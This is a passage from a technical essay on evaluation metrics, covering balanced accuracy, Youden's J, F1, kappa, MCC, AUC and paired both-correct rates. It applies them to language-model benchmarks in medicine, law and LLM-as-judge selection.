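The formula is older than the name "balanced accuracy". Finley, the army sergeant who forecast tornadoes, predicted 54.9% of the tornadoes and gave a false alarm in 2.6% of the cases without one. The difference, 0.523, is his score on the measure C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884, which weather researchers still call the Peirce skill score. His balanced accuracy is 76%. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the same formula in the journal *Cancer* in 1950, as an index for rating diagnostic tests. Brodersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Balanced Accuracy and Its Posterior Distribution*, made the case for the averaged form in machine learning. They argued that the usual practice of averaging accuracies over repeated splits of the data makes a biased classifier look better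 than it is when the classes are uneven. They proposed reporting balanced accuracy instead, with a probability distribution showing how uncertain it is.

### Two definitions for many classes

With more than two classes, "balanced accuracy" can refer to more than one formula. Collot and colleagues average the recalls, as above. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, treats each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative, then averages the sensitivities and specificities across all classes. A no-skill system has an expected sensitivity of qᵢ and a specificity of 1 − qᵢ for class i, so its expected score under the survey's definition is 0.5 for any number of classes. On a ten-class test, a score of 0.5 is therefore chance level under the survey's definition but five times chance level under Collot and colleagues' definition.

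When classes are equal in size, balanced accuracy is linearly related to J computed for each class against the rest and then averaged. Collot and colleagues state that this relation holds with many classes, but it can fail when the classes differ in size. For example, a test might have 10 items of class A, 10 of B and 80 of C. One system gets A and B right and calls every C an "A". Another gets A and C right and calls every B an "A". Both have a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, but the averaged J is 0.37 for the first and 0.63 for the second, because the first wrongly answers "A" on 80 of the 90 items outside that class and the second on only 10. An evaluator who wants zero to mean chance can instead rescale balanced accuracy itself, with 1/k as the baseline, which gives both systems 0.5.

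### Diagnosing ADHD from brain scans

Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, tested whether language models can diagnose ADHD from brain scans turned into text. They used scans of 768 people, 280 with ADHD and 488 controls. For each person, they measured how closely activity in 116 brain regions rose and fell together, kept the 667 strongest links, and gave the list to six models, which each answered "ADHD" or "Control". Roy and Saifuddin repeated this in six formats, which varied whether and where the prompt named the brain regions, and whether it showed raw correlations or values standardised against the whole group.

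Always answering "Control" is correct for 488 of the 768 people, or 63.5%. The table shows five of the 36 results, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published recalls.

| Model and format | Recall, ADHD | Recall, controls | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, raw values, regions named in a separate list | 1.1% | 99.2% | 63.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5, raw values, regions named in each link | 0% | 100% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
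| Llama 3.1, raw values, no names | 19.1% | 82.7% | 59.6% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1, standardised values, no names | 92.8% | 4.7% | 36.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, standardised values, regions named in each link | 96.8% | 3.3% | 37.3% | 50.0% |

The first row has the highest accuracy in the study and the only one above 63.5%. Qwen2.5 got there by answering "Control" for nearly everyone, and it recognised only about 3 of the people with ADHD. Its lead of 0.2 points over the constant answer is an artefact, because Roy and Saifuddin left unreadable replies out of the score, which slightly changed the mix of controls and people with ADHD. From the row's accuracy and recalls, the identity for accuracy gives a control share of 63.8% among the people who were left, so a constant "Control" would have beaten the model on the replies that counted. The mix also changed in the second row, where the model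 answered "Control" every time and still scored less than 63.5%.

The Llama rows would mislead a reader in the opposite way, by suggesting a large loss of ability. Accuracy drops from 59.6% to 36.9% when standardised values replace the raw ones because the new format switched Llama's default answer from "Control" to "ADHD", the rarer class. Llama had no measurable skill even with the raw values. Over all 36 results, accuracy runs from 36.9% to 63.7%, while balanced accuracy stays between 46.0% and 52.6%.

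A model can read its input and still score at chance. In another part of the study, Roy and Saifuddin asked for the ten most connected pairs of brain networks. GPT-5.6 Luna named at least six of them correctly for 751 of the 768 people, but its balanced accuracy on the diagnosis never rose above 51.3%.

### Clinical triage

Models with real skill can also have similar accuracies and very different balanced accuracies. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave five older models descriptions of patients from sources such as exam questions and an online forum where doctors give advice. For each patient, the model answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or a referral. Three doctors answered the same questions, and their majority vote became the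 correct label. The labels were so imbalanced that always giving the more common answer would achieve between 83.8% and 85.5% accuracy, depending on the question.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 0.900 |
| Doctors | 90.5% | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 0.707 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 0.736 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 0.664 |

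Llama's accuracy is within a point of the doctors' and almost 12 points above DeepSeek's, but its balanced accuracy is 18 points below the doctors' and slightly below DeepSeek's. On the question about managing at home, Llama had the highest accuracy, 90.7% against the doctors' 85.4%, but a balanced accuracy of 0.739 against their 0.837. The formula for the gap implies that Llama was right on about 98% of the cases with the common answer and only about half of those with the rare one, while the doctors were right on roughly 86% and 81%. Although the doctors were clearly not guessing, their accuracy on this question was at most 1.6 points higher than always giving the common answer would achieve.

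The doctors' scores are probably inflated, though, because the votes that set the correct label appear to be the same ones that Gourabathina and colleagues then scored. With three voters, at least two always agree with the majority, so the doctors' pooled accuracy can't fall below 67%. Three doctors who tossed coins would average 75% on both accuracy and balanced accuracy. The proof of the 50% baseline doesn't cover them, because their tosses help decide the right answer. The models had no vote, so their baseline is still 50%. GPT-4o's narrow lead is therefore a little more impressive than it looks, and the other models' deficits are a little smaller.

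Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote the descriptions in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. When they removed the patient's gender, DeepSeek's balanced accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 0.809 to 0.511, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although its accuracy was still 59.5%.

### LegalBench in 2023 and 2026

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal reasoning tasks, 112 of which have two possible answers, such as whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. It scores the classification tasks by class-balanced accuracy because the labels in some of them are unevenly distributed. Some other tasks are scored differently, such as by F1 for extracting names from court complaints and by a legally trained grader for open questions about legal rules.

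The "issue-spotting" tasks ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post on a legal advice forum raises an immigration issue, so the chance level for balanced accuracy is 50%. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 averaged 82.9%. Two open models, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and BLOOM-7B, averaged 50.2% and 50.6%, about as well as guessing. With plain accuracy, a reader would have needed the class counts of every task to see that.

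Vicuna-7B averaged 3.9%, a score too low to come from guessing or from bias toward one label. Guha and colleagues required an exact match with the label, so most of the model's replies probably matched neither "Yes" nor "No".

The floor is less clear in the other categories. In one task, the model must choose which of five levels of distinctiveness a trademark has, from generic ("Salt" for packaged salt) to fanciful (an invented word), so the floor is 20%. Guha and colleagues average the score on this task with scores from two-answer tasks and from a task scored by F1, so the category has no simple chance level.

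Vals AI now runs a public leaderboard on the same collection. In October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%. The column heading is "Accuracy", and the page doesn't mention balancing by class. Vals AI says in its general description of its methods that accuracy includes both strict checks and rubric-based grades from a language model. The LegalBench score also includes free-response questions.

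The 88.56% therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 82.9%, which is a balanced score for one category. Both evaluations include LLaMA 2, which allows a rough check. The plain mean of its five category scores in 2023 is 50.6% for the 13B version and 47.0% for the 7B version, while Vals AI lists 53.7% and 51.9%. These small differences suggest that the two scales are not far apart for weak models, but they could come from the metric, the prompts or the mix of tasks. The top three models are within 0.3 points of each other, so the choice of metric could easily decide their order. Vals AI calls the overall score largely saturated and finds the category scores more informative. The best models reach about 92% on issue-spotting but no more than 84% on rhetorical analysis.

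### What equal weights cost

Because balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, an item in a small class counts for more than one in a large class. With k classes, each item in a class of n is worth 1/(k × n) of the total score. In the running example, each faulty note is worth half a percentage point and each clean note about 0.06, so a missed error lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. That may suit a hospital better than accuracy, which counts the two mistakes equally. But the ratio depends on the mix of notes in the test, not on how much a missed error harms a patient. With 20 faulty notes in 1,000, it would be 49 to one.

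With many classes, a few items can have a large effect on balanced accuracy. Suppose a test has nine classes of 500 items and one class of five, and a system has a recall of 90% on each of the nine large classes. Its balanced accuracy is 91% if it gets all five rare items right and 81% if it gets none right, a ten-point difference from about 0.1% of the test. Each rare item counts as much as 100 items from a large class, so one lucky guess or answer-key mistake on a rare item moves the score by two points.

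For example, if Ali and colleagues had kept the 15 rarest of the 20 specialties in their Bangla symptom descriptions and reported balanced accuracy, those 15 would have determined three quarters of the score.

Dropping rare classes makes the score steadier but removes what may be the hardest and most important cases. Merging them into one class such as "other" keeps them in the test but makes the task easier. If the rare classes are kept separate, the evaluator should report each class's recall next to its number of items. *Model validation in machine learning* also recommends class-by-class results, because an average can show that a system is weak without showing which classes it is weak on.

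## F1, kappa, correlation and AUC beside balanced accuracy

The system in the running example finds 60% of the faulty notes and clears 90% of the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75 whatever share of the notes is faulty. Most other popular scores change with that share. For example, the system's precision is 0.06 if one note in a hundred is faulty and 0.86 if half of them are.

### Precision and F1

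Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, depends on the prevalence π:

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

A no-skill system flags faulty and clean notes at the same rate. That rate cancels out of the formula, so the no-skill system's precision is about equal to the prevalence, π. In the running example, this baseline is 0.10 and the evaluated system's precision is 0.40. If 500 of the 1,000 notes contained errors, the evaluated system would flag 300 faulty notes and 50 clean ones, giving a precision of 0.86 against a baseline of 0.50.

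A system can get high precision by flagging only the one note it is surest about. F1 guards against this, because the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so if someone added 10,000 clean notes to the running example and the system cleared them all, its F1 would still be 0.48.

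If a share π of the notes contain errors, a program that flags a share q of all notes at random has an F1 of about 2πq / (π + q). F1 rises with q, reaching 2π / (1 + π) when the program flags every note. With 500 faulty notes and 500 clean ones, always answering "error" gives 1,000 / (1,000 + 500) = 0.67, while tossing a coin gives 0.50. On the MEDEC clinical notes, always answering "error" scores 0.68, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An F1 of 0.67 for spotting acceptable papers in a balanced peer-review test would need to be compared with the F1 from accepting every paper, which is also 0.67.

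F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. In the running example, F1 is 0.48 with "error" as the positive class and 0.93 with "clean". Macro-F1 avoids the choice by averaging the two, which gives 0.70. With two classes, a no-skill system's expected macro-F1 can't be much above 0.50, and it reaches 0.50 only if the system flags the same share of items as are positive. Giving the same answer every time does worse, because the F1 for the other class is 0. Always answering "error" gives a macro-F1 of 0.33 on balanced data and 0.09 in the running example, where always answering "no error" gives 0.47.

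### Kappa and the Matthews correlation

Cohen's kappa comes from studies in which two people label the same items and a researcher wants to know how far they agree. It subtracts the agreement that would arise if both kept their own habits but ignored the items. For a system that flags a share q of the items,

e = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

kappa = (accuracy − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is the rescaled score with a baseline, e, that depends on how often the system gives each answer. In the running example, the system flags 15% of the notes. A blind system that also flagged 15% would be right 78% of the time, so e is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.78 and kappa is 0.09/0.22 = 0.41. Kappa is positive because the system's 87% accuracy is above this baseline. Rescaling the same accuracy against the constant answer's 90% would give −0.30.

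The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, the correct labels and the system's answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the running example, MCC is 45,000 / 107,121 = 0.42. Kappa and MCC both have a maximum of 1, and random flagging has an expected score of 0 on both. For a constant answer, the MCC formula gives 0/0, which is treated as 0 by convention.

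Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that connects MCC to Youden's J, and the same algebra works for kappa:

MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

kappa = J × 2π(1 − π) / (π(1 − q) + q(1 − π))

All three have the same sign, and they are equal when the system flags exactly as many items as there are positives. Otherwise, MCC and kappa depend on prevalence as well as on the system. The table shows the running example's system on three mixes of notes.

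| Score | No-skill system | 1% faulty | 10% faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | the prevalence | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| F1 | at best 0.02, 0.18 and 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | at best 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

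F1 is highest on the balanced notes, but there it is only 0.04 above the score from flagging every note. When 10% of the notes contain errors, F1 is lower but 0.30 above the score from flagging every note.

### ROC AUC

Some systems give each item a score, such as the probability that it contains an error, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which items are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, which is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

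Suppose two faulty notes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean notes have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a faulty note with a clean one, and the faulty note has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. The 74% and 75% that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 achieved in telling true biological hypotheses from false ones are AUCs. They were good despite the poor Brier scores because AUC depends only on how the models ranked the hypotheses.

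Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the class balance, as *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026) notes. If a system gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at the point given by its false-alarm rate f and sensitivity s. The area under them is (s + 1 − f)/2, which is balanced accuracy, so the system in the running example also has an AUC of 0.75.

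A system that outputs scores instead of verdicts can have a high AUC and still perform badly at the threshold its users choose. AUC also does not show the number of false alarms when positives are rare, as *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out. If one note in a hundred is faulty, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate barely moves the ROC curve but adds about as many false alarms as there are faulty notes. Chicco and Jurman (2023) recommend reporting MCC instead in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

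### Choosing an AI judge

Developers often compare language models by how frequently their replies break a safety rule or pass a task. There are too many replies for people to read, so developers use another language model as a judge. To choose the judge, they test several candidates on a smaller set of replies that people have already labelled. Collot and colleagues argue that they should pick the candidate with the highest balanced accuracy.

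Suppose a share x of a model's replies really break the rule. A judge flags some of these and raises false alarms on some of the others, so the measured share is

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

For two models whose true rates differ by Δx, the false-alarm terms partly cancel, and the measured difference is

Δy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δx = J × Δx

A judge with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a J of 0.5. If two models break the rule in 10% and 20% of their replies, this judge flags 15% and 20%, so it measures a difference of 5 points instead of 10. A judge with a J of 0.8 would measure a difference of 8 points. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy also has the highest J, so it shrinks differences least.

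Collot and colleagues give a case from their own work, with 1,000 labelled replies of which 8.3% were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so its accuracy is lower. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either. Of the metrics compared here, only balanced accuracy ranks judge A above judge B. When two models truly differ, the difference measured with judge A is 61% of the true one, compared with 49% for judge B.

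They also simulated 100,000 selections. Each had three judges, with sensitivity and false-alarm rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models that broke the rule in 1% to 50% of their replies. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. Picking a judge at random would find the best one about a third of the time.

| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
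|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Five models make ten pairs. Choosing by F1 puts an average of almost one pair per ranking in the wrong order, compared with about a third of a pair when choosing by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy's advantage over accuracy grew when violations were rare in the labelled set.

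The setup favours J, however, because the simulated judges vary more in quality than real candidates tend to. The two rates are drawn independently, so half of the judges flag innocent replies more often than violations, and most of the others differ widely in quality. Collot and colleagues don't give the prevalence of the labelled set behind the main results, and they give its size as 800 examples in the text but 2,000 in the appendix.

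The argument also leaves out sampling noise. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, any judge with a positive J will rank the models correctly, given enough replies. The choice of judge affects the ranking only because a limited number of replies makes the measured rates noisy. This noise is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of replies the judge flags. How clearly a small difference between two models stands out therefore depends on J / √(q(1 − q)), which is MCC times a constant for judges compared at the same prevalence.

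In Collot and colleagues' other real case, balanced accuracy and MCC favour different judges. With 20% violations, judge A catches 25% of them and clears 97.5% of the innocent replies, while judge B catches 20% and never raises a false alarm. Collot and colleagues prefer A because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for B. But A's MCC is 0.35 and B's is 0.41, and detecting the same small difference between two models would take about a third more replies with A. In the first case, the MCCs are nearly tied at 0.43 and 0.42. The simulation didn't test MCC. Evaluators who use it should calculate it from sensitivity and specificity at the prevalence expected in the models' replies, which may differ from that of the labelled set.

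### Judges that treat models differently

The argument for J also depends on a judge making the same kinds of mistakes on every model's replies. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a language model acting as judge may favour replies from models in its own family.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the answers were right. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 4's figures were 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but by the two judges' raw verdicts it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate.

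A standard correction undoes the shrinking when the judge's error rates are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

A measured 15% from a judge with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity becomes (0.15 + 0.9 − 1)/0.5 = 10%, the correct value. But dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with the same estimates, Gemma 3 fell even further behind, by 33.0 points under one judge and 21.8 under the other. A method that used answers with known marks from each model separately put Gemma 3 ahead, though by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy can prevent this kind of failure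 only if the evaluator measures balanced accuracy separately on each model's replies.

### Precision when positives are rare

Besides comparing models, a judge can flag cases for people to review. A moderator who has to read every flagged post, or a doctor who has to follow up every alert, cares about how many of the flags are right.

A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, run on 10,000 items of which 1% are positive, flags 90 of the 100 positives and 990 of the 9,900 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but its precision is 90/1,080, or 8%. On a balanced test set, its precision would be 90%. If a paper reported only the balanced test, a moderator reading it would have no warning that eleven in twelve flags will be wrong when 1% of items are positive.

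Much better systems have the same problem when positives are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a language model that labels posts when one in a thousand breaks the rules. With 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the model has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but about half of its flags are false and the measured share of violations is nearly double the true share.

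These systems may still be useful. In the example with 1% prevalence, only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged items are positive, so an inexpensive first check could set most items aside and leave the rest for people. Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on the consequences of missed cases and wasted checks, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the judge with the higher balanced accuracy may have the lower precision, as their judge A does.

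### Does the score need a correction for chance?

Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly on the grounds that correcting for chance "is irrelevant when the ground truth is known". That objection is weak, because a judge can still agree with known answers by luck. J is itself corrected for chance, since its expected score is 0 for every no-skill system.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who tested 21 AI judges in *Reliability without Validity*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the raw share of matching verdicts, the usual check on judges, overstates how well they tell good replies from bad because it is not corrected for chance.

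The better objection to kappa is that it depends on prevalence. In the table above, kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.09 as errors become rarer, although the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Other proposals

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* describes J as a bet at fair odds. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) recommends a version of J for any number of classes, called "informedness". Informedness is easy to interpret. If a system knows the answer to half of the questions and guesses the rest in proportion to the class frequencies, its accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test is 75%, but its informedness is 50%, the share of questions to which it knew the answer.

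With many classes, informedness can differ greatly from scores that weight all classes equally. In one of the paper's tests, a model chose among 5,336 possible answers to questions about images. Its accuracy was 66.9%, its informedness 64.6% and its macro-F1 10.8%. The model did well on common answers and poorly on thousands of obscure ones, which lowered macro-F1 much more than informedness.

The numbers in the paper's most striking example are inconsistent, though. On WNLI, a two-class language test, it reports an accuracy of 56.3% and an informedness of −43.1% as evidence that accuracy hid worse-than-chance performance. An informedness of −0.431 means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.569. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it could reach 56.3% only if about 99% of the items belonged to one class. The paper's guessing baseline of 51.8% rules that out, so either the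 accuracy or the informedness is probably wrong. On a balanced test, this informedness would correspond to an accuracy of about 28%.

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2021), prove that no metric for two classes has every property one might want. Three of the properties conflict:

- Monotonicity means that correcting a single wrong answer always raises the score.
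- Constant baseline means that blind systems all have the same expected score, however often they give each answer.
- Distance means that the score can be turned into a measure of how far apart two sets of labels are. If a system's answers are close to the key, and the key is close to the truth, then the answers can't be far from the truth. This is valuable when the key contains errors.

The proof uses a test with one positive item. One program flags one item at random and another flags two, so a constant baseline requires them to have the same expected score. Together with the distance property, this implies that missing the positive item and raising one false alarm scores no higher than missing it and raising two. That contradicts monotonicity, which requires the result with one false alarm to score higher.

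Accuracy has the distance property, which balanced accuracy, kappa, MCC and F1 lack. Balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC have a constant baseline, but accuracy and F1 don't. If the distance property isn't needed, Gösgens and colleagues recommend MCC for two classes and suggest a symmetric version of balanced accuracy for more than two. The symmetric version also takes account of how often the system is right when it gives each answer.

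They also tested how much the choice of metric matters in practice, using a weather service's rain forecasting model and six thresholds for turning its probabilities into yes or no. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked two thresholds differently in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy was higher at high thresholds and balanced accuracy was higher at low ones. Kappa and MCC ranked them differently in 6.7%.

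The case for MCC, as Chicco and colleagues point out, is that it can be close to 1 only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of "no" answers that are right are all high. High balanced accuracy guarantees high values for only three of the four. In one of their examples, a disease affects 101 people in 100,001, and a test finds 100 of them but wrongly flags 5,000 healthy people. J is 0.94, but precision is 2% and MCC is 0.14 because most of the people flagged are healthy.

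But 0.14 could also mislead a reader into thinking that the test is hardly better than guessing. Chicco and colleagues concede this, and give the example of students who copy a quarter, half or three quarters of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share they copied, whatever the mix of yes and no answers, but MCC can differ from it. They also concede that MCC can't be compared across datasets. A classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity has an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data, while a better one with 80% on both has only 0.3 when 5% of the items are positive.

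Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, who work on predicting the properties of chemicals, propose to calculate MCC as if half the items were positive:

balanced MCC = J / √(1 − (sensitivity − specificity)²)

For the running example this is 0.52, the MCC in the last column of the table. It no longer depends on the mix, so it can be compared across test sets, but it also no longer reflects low precision where positives are rare, which was the main reason to prefer MCC. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) calls the debate over MCC on imbalanced data inconclusive. I think this is because one side wants a score that describes the system, and the other wants one that describes how the system will do on a particular mix of items. Readers can calculate every score in the table from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so a paper that reports all three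 supports both uses.

### HealthBench's 0.709

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a model's reply meets criteria written by doctors. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of doctors and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 graded replies and got 0.707. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), three AI graders agreed with experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 verdicts about difficult clinical cases.

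Ismail and colleagues warn against comparing their agreement percentages with HealthBench's macro-F1 of 0.709. They write that macro-F1 has a floor of 0.50, while the floor for raw agreement depends on the mix of labels. (More exactly, 0.50 is the highest macro-F1 a blind grader can expect, as shown above.) *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the doctors answered "met" in 77.0% of 60,896 judgements. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44. If a grader answers "met" as often as the doctors do, a macro-F1 of 0.709 corresponds to about 79% agreement, two points more than always answering "met" would get.

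In the tests by Ismail and colleagues, the experts marked 211 of the 552 criteria as met, so always answering "not met" would agree with them 62% of the time. If a grader's mistakes were split evenly between wrongly answering "met" and wrongly answering "not met", 94% agreement would mean a macro-F1 of about 0.93. Even on the same scale, the gap between 0.93 and 0.709 is large, but much of it may come from the labels.

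HealthBench compares the grader with each doctor separately, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. Most cases have two doctors, and when they disagree, a grader can match only one of them. Even a perfect grader would therefore agree with at most about 89% of the judgements. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored the doctors against each other on the same data and got a macro-F1 of 0.672, below GPT-4.1's 0.709. Ismail and colleagues had one expert label per criterion, and when at least two of the three AI graders disagreed with it, the expert looked at it again. Any label the expert then changed would have raised the agreement.

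Macro-F1 and raw agreement can also coincide. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that two doctors agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512. These figures imply that chance agreement was 50%, so the doctors must have answered "met" about half of the time. An agreement of 75.6% is about 26 points above what a constant answer would get on those labels, but below what it would get on HealthBench's original labels.

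## Matched pairs: why a yes-or-no task can have a 25 percent baseline

The scores covered so far treat every note as a separate item. But most of MEDEC's faulty exam notes have a clean twin, a nearly identical note based on the same story. In a paired test, the model reads the two notes separately, without being told that they are paired. It earns a point only if it flags the faulty note and does not flag the clean one. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs that earn a point. A coin toss gets each note right half the time and both right a quarter of the time, so the baseline is 25%.

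*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced this kind of scoring for language tasks in general. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items, often with different correct answers, and a model passes only if it gets every item right. For example, one question might ask which of two plant genera has more species, and the other might ask which has fewer. A model that always answers with the more familiar name gets one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50% and its both-correct rate is zero.

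### The four outcomes of a pair

| | Clears the clean note | Flags the clean note |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the faulty note | both correct | both flagged |
| Misses the faulty note | both cleared | both wrong |

A "both wrong" pair is a reversal, because the model flags the clean note and clears the faulty one.

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in the top row, and specificity the share in the left column. If a model's two answers are independent, so that flagging the faulty note makes it no more or less likely to flag the clean one, the shares multiply:

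both-correct rate = sensitivity × specificity

The system in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, would get both notes right in 54% of pairs. It would flag both in 6%, clear both in 36% and get both wrong in 4%.

Without independence, the two rates still limit the result. Every both-correct pair includes a flagged faulty note and a cleared clean one, so

both-correct rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity

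which is 60% for this system. A stamp that flags everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore a both-correct rate of 0, although its F1 on the same notes is 0.67.

The both-correct rate also has a lower limit, which *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) derives by counting. If a model gets 150 of the 200 items in 100 pairs right, its 50 mistakes can affect at most 50 pairs, so at least 50 pairs must be fully correct. In general, the both-correct rate lies between 2 × accuracy − 1 and the accuracy itself. Half of the items in a paired test are positive, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy and the lower limit equals Youden's J. In the running example, the lower limit is 50%, which leaves a range of only 10 points.

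### Fifteen open models on clinical notes

In August 2026, Zhang and Beheshti applied this scoring to 15 models with downloadable weights, including five with extra training on medical text. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The four test sets were the exam-based notes from MEDEC, the English and Chinese parts of a benchmark called MedErrBench, and a Japanese benchmark called MedRECT. The MEDEC notes aren't labeled by pair, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared words, which gave 286 pairs. The other three sets supplied 104, 100 and 190 pairs.

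Each model ran four times on each set, once for each combination of two prompts (neutral and cautious) and two ways of generating text (always taking the most likely word, or sampling), for 240 runs in total. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, while F1 went as high as 0.80. The highest F1 came from the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes are faulty and flagging every note scores 0.78.

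Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25% across the four sets. The table shows seven of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the both-wrong rate is the both-correct rate minus J, as explained below. These columns are approximate because the published sensitivity and specificity include some notes without a twin.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both correct | J | Both wrong |
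|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 0.21 | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 0.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% | 0.15 | 5% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 43.4% | 65.0% | 20.0% | 0.08 | 12% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 56.4% | 49.4% | 12.1% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 0.00 | 7% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.01 | 3% |

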